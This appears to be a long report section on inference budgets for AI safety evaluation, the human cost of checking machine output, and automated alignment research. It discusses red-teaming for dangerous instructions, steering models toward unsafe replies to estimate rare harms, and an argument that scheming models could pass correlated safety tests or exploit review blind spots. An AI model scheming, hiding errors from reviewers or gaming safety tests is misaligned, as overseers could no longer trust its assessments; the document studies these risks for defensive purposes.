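### Longer attempts

The widest comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench covers command-line work, SWE-Bench Pro software engineering, FrontierMath expert-level mathematics, HealthBench medical advice, and Humanity's Last Exam specialist questions from many fields. The paper also includes the Institute's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, which bring the number of models to 12.

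Each model made ten attempts at every task in the main experiment, five with feedback and five without. An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and include up to 999 submissions. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. A judge model ended an attempt if the agent kept submitting the same answer. For most benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right.

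The table compares results at each benchmark's usual published budget with results at the Institute's larger budget. The last column gives a rough estimate of the improvement's cost. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of $60 for earlier security runs of up to 50 million tokens and about $80 for runs of up to 100 million, so the estimate assumes $1 per million tokens. The estimate is an upper limit because many attempts ended before using their whole budget.

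| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain | Highest cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | $42 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | $77 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | $214 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About $5,200 |
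| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Not applicable: partial credit |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, so one problem changes the score by 8.3 percentage points, and because the gain varied widely between models.

The gains also depend on the starting budget. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, and the 0.3-point gain starts from the top of that range. Press figures with a different starting budget aren't comparable with these.

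On the cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, while on HealthBench every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000. The cybersecurity result matters more to a safety team than the average gains, because a test that stops too early can miss a dangerous capability.

### A stronger model

McFadyen and colleagues also measured what newer models add when the token budget stays the same. They looked at reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many output tokens a solution takes).

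Reach improved most. For tasks of average difficulty, it rose by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the security challenges, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro between the oldest and newest models. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the security challenges and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

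Extra tokens can't fully replace a better model. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A team still using an old model may therefore get little from a larger budget until it upgrades.

These comparisons hold tokens constant, but a stronger model usually costs more per token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compared a cheap and an expensive model at equal cost on red-teaming, a safety task in which a model writes requests meant to draw dangerous instructions out of a target. The aim was to find the single request most likely to work. The budget paid for 10,000 to 90,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

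Neither model was clearly the better choice. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in only 54% of the 223 combinations of budget and price. Jones and colleagues tried to predict the winner from a pilot of 100 to 1,000 requests per model. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, or 79% when one model's best request was over 100 times more likely to work than the other's.

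However, a pilot can be expensive. If Sonnet costs ten times as much as Haiku, 1,000 pilot requests to Sonnet cost as much as 10,000 to Haiku, which was the entire smallest budget. Both models are now old, so the method is more useful than the result.

### Feedback during an attempt

Checking can also improve an attempt while it is still running. In the Institute's feedback condition, the harness showed the agent whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it scored. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

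Allowing more than one submission raised scores on every benchmark. The gain over the first submission alone was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. It was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and about 10 on TerminalBench.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded. On TerminalBench, though, agents with feedback got 90% of the benefit within five submissions, while agents without it needed 14.

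Most of the benefit on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro came from the first three or four submissions. After that, agents usually repeated themselves until the judge stopped them. A limit of about five submissions would save money on such tasks and lose little of the benefit.

The condition without feedback still scored agents on their best submission, but in real work somebody has to identify which submission is best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents kept correct answers once they had them. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

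A safety team can supply reliable feedback when a program can score the result, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Fuzzy tasks have no answer key, so feedback has to come from a specialist or a judge that can be wrong.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues then asked how best to use a fixed number of tokens. They compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that used a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

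| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
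| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten attempts did much better on the two benchmarks where an agent only has to answer a question. On the other three, which give the agent tools and an environment that changes as it works, the advantage was small and appeared only with large budgets. The last column shows how many tokens an attempt needs before it is worth starting another. Ten attempts became worthwhile on Humanity's Last Exam once each had about 22,000 tokens, while on TerminalBench each needed at least 500,000.

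Newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Splitting a budget may therefore help current models less than the averages suggest.

The team simulated the short attempts by cutting off recorded long ones at the smaller budget. An agent told that it had fewer tokens might have used them differently.

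The HealthBench gain may also be overstated. The team counted any score above the median as a pass, and the judge's scores were noisy. A count based on the best of ten scores favours the errors that were too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they were as often too high as too low, which is true of an average but not of this count.

The judge for Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, accepting only one of 2,186 answers that two stronger models had both marked wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of bad answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k bad answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For ten bad answers, that chance is about 0.5% with this judge and 40% with a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers.

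### The chance of at least one success

The same formula gives the benefit of repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations. At that rate, ten independent investigations would have a 75% chance of at least one success, and 22 would have a 95% chance. Yet when Anthropic pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate was 42%.

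Real gains fall short partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 26% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set on any attempt, and no chance of finding those in the other half. Its average success rate is still 13%, but ten attempts at each flaw would find only 48% of all flaws, because attempts at the second half never succeed.

The Institute's results show how large this effect can be. On Humanity's Last Exam, single attempts solved about 30% of questions within their first 64,000 tokens. The ten short attempts had 500,000 tokens each, so each should have done at least as well. If every question had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, but they solved only 61%.

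Differences in difficulty can't explain Anthropic's result as easily, because its game had only one model with one flaw. Any blind spot shared by all the investigations is already reflected in the 13% success rate of a single investigation. If the investigations ran separately, the loss probably came from the step that combined their findings. With ten investigations, the success rate would fall from 75% to 42% if that step selected the right answer in 56% of the cases where at least one investigation had found it.

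Even an imperfect combining step can save money. Suppose an investigation costs $1 and a specialist's 15-minute check of its answer costs $25, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. If a team runs and checks one investigation at a time until it finds the flaw, the average cost is $26 divided by 0.13, or $200. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of success but doesn't lower the average cost of each success. If the team pools ten investigations, sends only the combined answer to the specialist and succeeds 42% of the time, each success costs about $83, plus the cost of combining.

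A stronger model can also be worth a much higher price, because most of the money is spent on checking. At $10 an investigation, a tenfold increase, it would match the $200 with a success rate of 17.5%, which is an improvement of less than five percentage points.

### When extra samples make results worse

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to use parallel attempts when nobody can check them all. A model writes N responses, a scoring program rates them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger N can lower the quality of the response the user keeps.

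The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Three small models each wrote 512 responses to every problem, and two scoring models rated the responses. The table shows how accuracy changed when a scoring model chose from 256 responses, compared with taking the first response.

| Model that wrote the responses | With the weaker scorer | With the better scorer |
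|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

With the weaker scorer, the score of the chosen response kept rising as N grew while accuracy fell, so a team that tracked only the score would have missed the decline. A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong response that the scorer greatly overrates, which best-of-N then chooses. For Qwen3.5-4B with this scorer, the best N was 1, so sampling more responses added cost and lowered accuracy.

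The remedy is to check some responses for correctness before choosing N. Schweisthal and colleagues developed a method that estimates accuracy for each possible N using one checked response per problem. Choosing the N with the highest estimate lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in 73% of trials. A more cautious rule, which raises N only if the estimated improvement is larger than the uncertainty, reduced this to 14%.

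The method needs a lot of checked data when N is large. At N = 256, the 3,973 checked responses carried about as much information as 25, because few of them resembled the responses that best-of-N would choose. A safety team could instead check the chosen responses directly. Checking 100 responses chosen with one value of N and 100 chosen with another would cost about $1,700 at five minutes per response. This would reliably detect only differences of roughly 14 percentage points or more, which is enough to expose a bad judge but not a loss of 1.5 points.

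These results come from small models and school mathematics. The mechanism should carry over to any task where an LLM judge chooses among the answers, but the value of N at which harm begins will probably differ.

### Showing that a behaviour is rare

Some safety questions need many samples however good the model or the judge is. A developer may want to show that a model gives a harmful reply less than once in 10,000 requests. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

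n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful replies is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples if none are harmful, or about 47,000 if exactly one is.

The estimate below gives the cost of 30,000 samples in October 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5 and on a cheap model assumed to cost a twentieth as much. Each single reply uses 500 input and 500 output tokens, and a judge uses 1,000 input and 100 output tokens. The last row uses the earlier estimate of 95 cents for a 30-turn Petri audit, which excludes the target's tokens.

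| 30,000 samples | Cheap model | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | $18 | $360 |
| Judging the replies | $9 | $180 |
| Full Petri audits | $1,425 | $28,500 |

A small team can afford single replies even on the expensive model, and the batch discount would halve the costs in the first two rows. Long conversations are too expensive, at least for a small group. The team can't save money by sampling from a cheaper target, since it has to test the model it is worried about. It can choose a cheaper judge or auditor, but a judge that misses harmful replies increases the number of samples the team needs. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam missed 12% of correct answers. If a safety judge missed the same share of harmful replies, the team would need about 34,000 samples instead of 30,000.

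False alarms take human time to check. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean replies would produce 300 false alarms in 30,000. Checking them at five minutes each would cost $2,500, far more than the combined cost of the replies and the judging.

Thirty thousand replies to one request bound the rate only for that request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that an innocent rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. A team that cares about ordinary use should therefore spread its samples over many requests.

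But sampling each request only once can miss many harmful replies. Angell and colleagues put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Results like these depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one clean reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, then with 10,000 replies per request it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests whose replies were all clean.

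### Estimating rare rates with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, to reduce the number of samples they needed. They first made an unsafe version of the target model by computing the average difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference while the model wrote. The altered model gave harmful replies much more often.

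They then sample from the altered model and correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply. The weight is the probability that the original model would write the reply divided by the probability that the altered model would. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. For example, if 100 of 500 replies are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

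The method works badly if the two models differ too much, because a few replies with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues keep the models close by blending their predictions for each word, or by switching to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination.

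At the Opus price in the table, 500 replies would cost $6. But an outside group couldn't use the method, which requires access to the model's internal activity and to the probability of each reply, on Opus. For now it suits developers and anyone testing open-weight models. It could also miss a kind of harmful reply that the altered model rarely writes. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000.

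Jones and colleagues address a different problem, which is predicting the worst request among many that nobody has tested. They estimate how likely each of 100 to 1,000 requests is to produce the behaviour, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of requests. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Near the top of the range, the share of requests that score above ψ tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

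log(share of requests above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer requests. If the line gives the scores of the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 requests, it also gives a forecast for the one-in-100,000 request.

When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, its forecast for dangerous instructions was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all tests of this kind, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method also gave useful forecasts of power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions in tests that varied the model's system prompt.

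How much the team saves depends on how it measures each probability. If it is looking for one exact answer, it can calculate the probability without generating any replies. For a broader behaviour it has to sample, and 100 replies to each of 1,000 requests makes 100,000 replies, more than the 30,000 needed for the simple bound. In return, the team gets a forecast about requests it hasn't tried. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of replies needed by using importance sampling and by no longer sampling requests that clearly won't be among the worst. Angell and colleagues have since combined importance sampling with a forecast for unseen requests.

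Both forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks that assumption.

### Tests, audits and experiments

Many short, separate calls suit the writing of test items because the items don't depend on one another. This is partly an inference from HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where separate attempts helped most, because none of these studies measured serial and parallel scaling on test writing. There is more direct evidence that checking generated items costs far more than producing them, as the earlier example showed, so spending on better generation is worthwhile if it lowers the rejection rate or the time a person needs per item. Generating several candidates and keeping the best can help, but only after the team has compared the judge's choices with an expert's.

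For audits, evidence from safety tasks suggests that several investigations work better than one, since pooling them raised the success rate of Anthropic's investigator agent. The red-teaming comparison also supports running a small pilot rather than always choosing the strongest model. How long each investigation should run is less clear. Anthropic's small trial found no measurable benefit from extended thinking in Petri audits. But an investigation in which the agent uses tools and builds on earlier findings is more like TerminalBench, where splitting the budget helped only when each attempt still had at least 500,000 tokens. A team could reasonably run a few investigations to the end, see when they tend to find the flaw, and set the limit just after that point.

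Experiments that a program can score suit long searches, because each result can guide the next attempt. The agents that worked on the ten alignment failures made most of their progress early, so a team can cut a search short and use the rest of the budget on another failure or on checking the best-scoring attempt. Those agents worked in parallel but shared their results, and McFadyen and colleagues did not test that combination. The Institute's benchmarks therefore can't show whether five agents that share a leaderboard are a better use of the budget than one agent that runs five times as long.

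Longer attempts look least promising for fuzzy research questions. The two Claude agents that tackled questions from unpublished conference papers had money to spare, and failed because of poor early choices. Feedback had a large effect on Humanity's Last Exam, so it may be worth paying a specialist to comment while the agent is choosing its data and method. This is only an inference, since telling an agent that its answer is wrong is much simpler than explaining why its experiment is too small.

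## Field reports on the human work of checking machine output

Many of the estimates so far assume a checking time, because safety teams have published few records of the hours they spend on it. Existing figures vary widely. Bowman had two hours to review audits of five models, while a proper review of one machine-written conference paper takes days. Neither figure shows what happens to reviewers when their workload keeps growing. The best evidence on that comes from software development, where code reviews are recorded.

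### Code review at AI developers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks by staff at leading laboratories. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" said that staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has written, although people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

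These are remarks by a few individuals, but Bodkin and colleagues also measured review of pull requests in 2,135 public code repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with visible AI use and to 46% on the rest.

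Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote slightly more comments than before but spread them over about three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages, and comments are an imperfect measure of attention.

People reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI use, the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with visible AI use. For 42 accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in 2024 to below 30%, although the drop was smaller in repositories that were active throughout.

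### A company where output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By the end of the study, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

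Pull requests increased 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

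Reviewers stayed about as active as before, with the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout. The share of pull requests that got a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number without a comment roughly quadrupled.

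He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or that these measures miss slow damage such as code becoming harder to maintain. A safety team would get even less feedback, because a faulty experiment doesn't crash a customer's system.

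By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. At $150 an hour, $19 would pay for less than eight minutes of a reviewer's time. The company adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending, so its output probably increased more than most companies' would.

### Reports of software vulnerabilities

People who maintain free software, like safety teams that use auditing agents, receive plausible reports of serious flaws, and an expert has to check whether each flaw is real.

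Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was receiving about two security reports a week and that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per genuine vulnerability. At $150 an hour, this time would cost $4,500 to $36,000 per genuine vulnerability. The project had paid an average of about $1,100 in rewards for each one.

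AI was only part of the problem. Stenberg identified about 20% of the reports as AI slop, and removing them all would have raised the valid share only to about 6%. He suspected that AI had helped write many others, but couldn't tell. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

LWN, a news site about free software, describes several deterrents that Stenberg tried. A form asked people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

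Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that the kernel security team's mailing list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that most of these were solid finds, but maintainers were spending their time on duplicates and on flaws they had fixed weeks before. Many reports were also less serious than their senders thought. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that the reporter has mistaken for security flaws.

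Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that a bug found with AI is hardly secret, since other people have probably found it too. Under the project's current rules, people report such bugs publicly and directly to the relevant maintainer, with a tested demonstration of the flaw.

An organised search can produce much better reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 free software projects. The scan produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. By May 2026, outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6% to be real. The unchecked reports could be worse if the firms started with the most promising ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for asking readers to trust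 these figures without releasing the details.

Even with so few false reports, people couldn't keep up. For each report, a checker reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes to the maintainers. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had passed on. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project.

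### The cost per confirmed finding

The cost per confirmed finding, calculated earlier for drafts of papers, also makes these cases comparable. It is the cost of generating and checking one report, divided by the share of reports that prove valid. If an agent writes a report for $1 and a person checks it in 30 minutes, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, each report costs $76. The table shows the cost per confirmed finding at this price and three others.

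| Generation cost per report | 50% valid | 10% valid | 1% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $350 | $1,750 | $17,500 |
| $10 | $170 | $850 | $8,500 |
| $1 | $152 | $760 | $7,600 |
| Free | $150 | $750 | $7,500 |

Reducing the cost of generating a report from $100 to $10 cuts the total by about half. Reducing it from $1 to nothing saves only 1.3%, whatever share of the reports is valid. Once a report costs less than about $8 to generate, generation makes up less than a tenth of the total, so cheaper inference hardly matters. Doubling the share of valid reports halves the cost.

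These figures assume that false reports take as long to check as real ones. If a person could dismiss a false report in five minutes, the cost at 1% validity would fall from $7,600 to about $1,400. False reports are therefore much more expensive to check when they are convincing, and curl received many convincing ones. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, curl's Daniel Stenberg complains of reports that take a long time to debunk and of people who go to extreme lengths to defend them.

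### When reports arrive faster than people check them

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and spends 30 minutes on each report can check 80 a week. If agents write 100 a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year it stands at 1,040 reports, which would take the reviewer 13 weeks to clear even if no more arrived.

The extra reports don't increase the number of confirmed findings. If 10% of reports are valid and the reviewer takes them in order, the team confirms eight findings a week whether the agents write 100 reports or 10,000. It can confirm more only by hiring reviewers, speeding up the checking or getting better at choosing which reports to read.

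Queues also form when reviewers have just enough time. In the simplest mathematical model, with one reviewer and reports that arrive at random, the average number waiting or under review is

u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the time that the reviewer is busy. The average is one report if the reviewer is busy half the time, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. A team that wants quick answers about a dangerous behaviour therefore has to leave its reviewers some free time.

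Reviewers can clear a queue by reading less carefully, so a short queue doesn't prove that they are keeping up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

### Ways to reduce the checking, and what they miss

Chen and colleagues used monitors for cheating and papers written before training to make their agents' work easier to check. Software maintainers and AI developers have tried or proposed other methods that a safety team could adopt.

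Removing duplicates helps when many agents or outside researchers find the same flaw. Suppose half of all reports are valid but each flaw is reported three times. At $76 per report, each distinct flaw costs $456 to confirm. If a program grouped the duplicates so that a person checked only one from each group, the cost would fall to $156. But the program might also group different flaws that have similar symptoms, and it wouldn't identify false reports.

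Requiring each report to include a demonstration that anyone can rerun eliminates many false reports before an expert reads them. For an audit, this could be the conversation that produced the bad behaviour, with the settings used. However, a demonstration that something happens doesn't show that it matters. In Anthropic's scan, about 31% of the confirmed flaws turned out to be less serious than the model had estimated. The requirement can also exclude rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one reply out of 100, ten attempts to reproduce it will all fail about 90% of the time. The claim that a model is safe has no equivalent demonstration.

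An LLM judge can screen the reports before a person checks them. Suppose 1% of reports are valid, and a judge that costs ten cents per report passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. From 1,000 reports, a person would check 108 and confirm nine. The cost per confirmed finding would be about $1,020 instead of $7,600. The judge would discard one in ten valid reports, and nobody would know which. If it favours its own model's output, or has the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the reports, the losses could be worse than its average error rate suggests.

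In sampled review, people thoroughly check a random selection of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research for up to about 90 minutes. Those people must explain the work without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, and cite an experiment in which people checked more when they felt accountable for a decision.

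The number of audits needed follows from the same reasoning as the number of samples needed to show that a behaviour is rare. When 5% of projects would fail, 45 audits give a 90% chance of catching at least one. When 25% would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread decline in understanding, which is Bodkin and colleagues' aim, but poor at finding a single disastrous mistake. If one project in 1,000 contains such a mistake, 45 audits have only a 4% chance of including it. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing projects that show signs of careless review. No AI company has yet tried the scheme.

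### When sound results lead to a wrong conclusion

All of these methods check results one at a time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps study the next. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model and uses it to help assess its successor.

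Reviewers may accept wrong results. Developers train agents on human approval, so agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Future agents may also use arguments that people can't follow. If agents produce a lot of research quickly, reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

The assessment can also be wrong even when every result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

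A simplified example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model passes all ten tests, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. The same ten passes now leave about a 2.5% chance of scheming, a hundred times higher. Any number of further tests based on the same theory would leave it above 2.4%, so the money would be better spent on testing the theory.

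Agents that share training data and methods are likely to produce evidence with this weakness, and so are human reviewers who share the same biases. In most sciences, later failures expose such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments contradicted it. In alignment, the failure that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think the existing remedies are enough. An agent could pick a few key papers for people to study, but people would then have to trust its choice. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions helps if those questions are easier to judge, but somebody still has to combine the answers correctly. They suggest, among other things, having an agent hide errors in a set of papers and measuring how many the reviewers find, much as planted flaws are used to test auditing agents.

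So far, this is an argument, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They are concerned about later agents that work on problems people judge poorly.

### The case that checking is easier than proposing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so Wen and colleagues chose a task whose outcomes can be graded. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers train agents on problems that lack such grading.

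This view is strongest when machine reports are compared with a person's own work. If a specialist would need 40 hours, or $6,000, to find a flaw unaided, reports at $76 each cost less per valid flaw as long as more than 1.3% are valid. With curl's 1.5 to 12 hours of checking per report, the threshold would be between about 4% and 30%. Machine reports can therefore overwhelm a project even though checking each one is easier than finding a flaw from scratch.

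The calculation only works if reviewers can tell which findings are valid. That is a reasonable assumption for a software flaw with a working demonstration, but a less safe one for a claim about how a future model will behave, where Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail. Experts rejected the two machine-written conference papers, which shows that people can still find basic faults in fuzzy research, but only with a lot of time.

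### How much there would be to read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much more text automated research could produce than people could read. He assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion a day. If 1,000 researchers each read for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute, together they would average nearly 90 million words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing capacity, which Lermen expects to double every seven months, the ratio would be about a million after four years.

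The assumed writing speed is high and comes from a figure for Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chen and colleagues' agents cost $4 an hour in model calls. At the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, that would buy at most about 56 output tokens a second, if nothing were spent on input. Their agents often had to wait for experiments, whereas Lermen assumes others would use the computing power in the meantime. At 56 tokens a second, the ratio would be about 600.

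Lermen also writes that Anthropic has already run thousands of automated alignment researchers in parallel, but Wen and colleagues ran teams of nine and mentioned thousands only as a possibility.

But the choice of unit matters most, because nobody needs to read every token. Five of Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 short papers in a two-day search. At that rate, 10,000 agents would produce 150,000 papers a day. Checking each for half an hour would take 75,000 hours a day, about 13 times what Lermen's 1,000 researchers could provide. If the researchers read only the top three papers from each search, they would need 1,500 hours a day, about a quarter of their time.

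That works only if half an hour is enough and the leaderboard puts the right papers at the top. If each paper needed two working days of expert review, the top three from every search would take more than eight times the hours available. A fuzzy question would have no reliable leaderboard, so the researchers would first have to find the papers worth reading.

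## Calculations of the inference needed to automate alignment research

Lermen assumed a number of agents and calculated how much they would write. A laboratory planning a research programme instead needs to know how many tokens it takes to do the work of one researcher. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of this number for alignment research.

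### Finnveden's estimate

Finnveden imagined a cautious group of AI developers a few months ahead of its rivals. The group keeps its lead until a stronger model would carry a serious risk of taking control from people. It then stops building stronger models and puts all its effort into alignment research while the rivals catch up, so each month of lead gives it one month of research.

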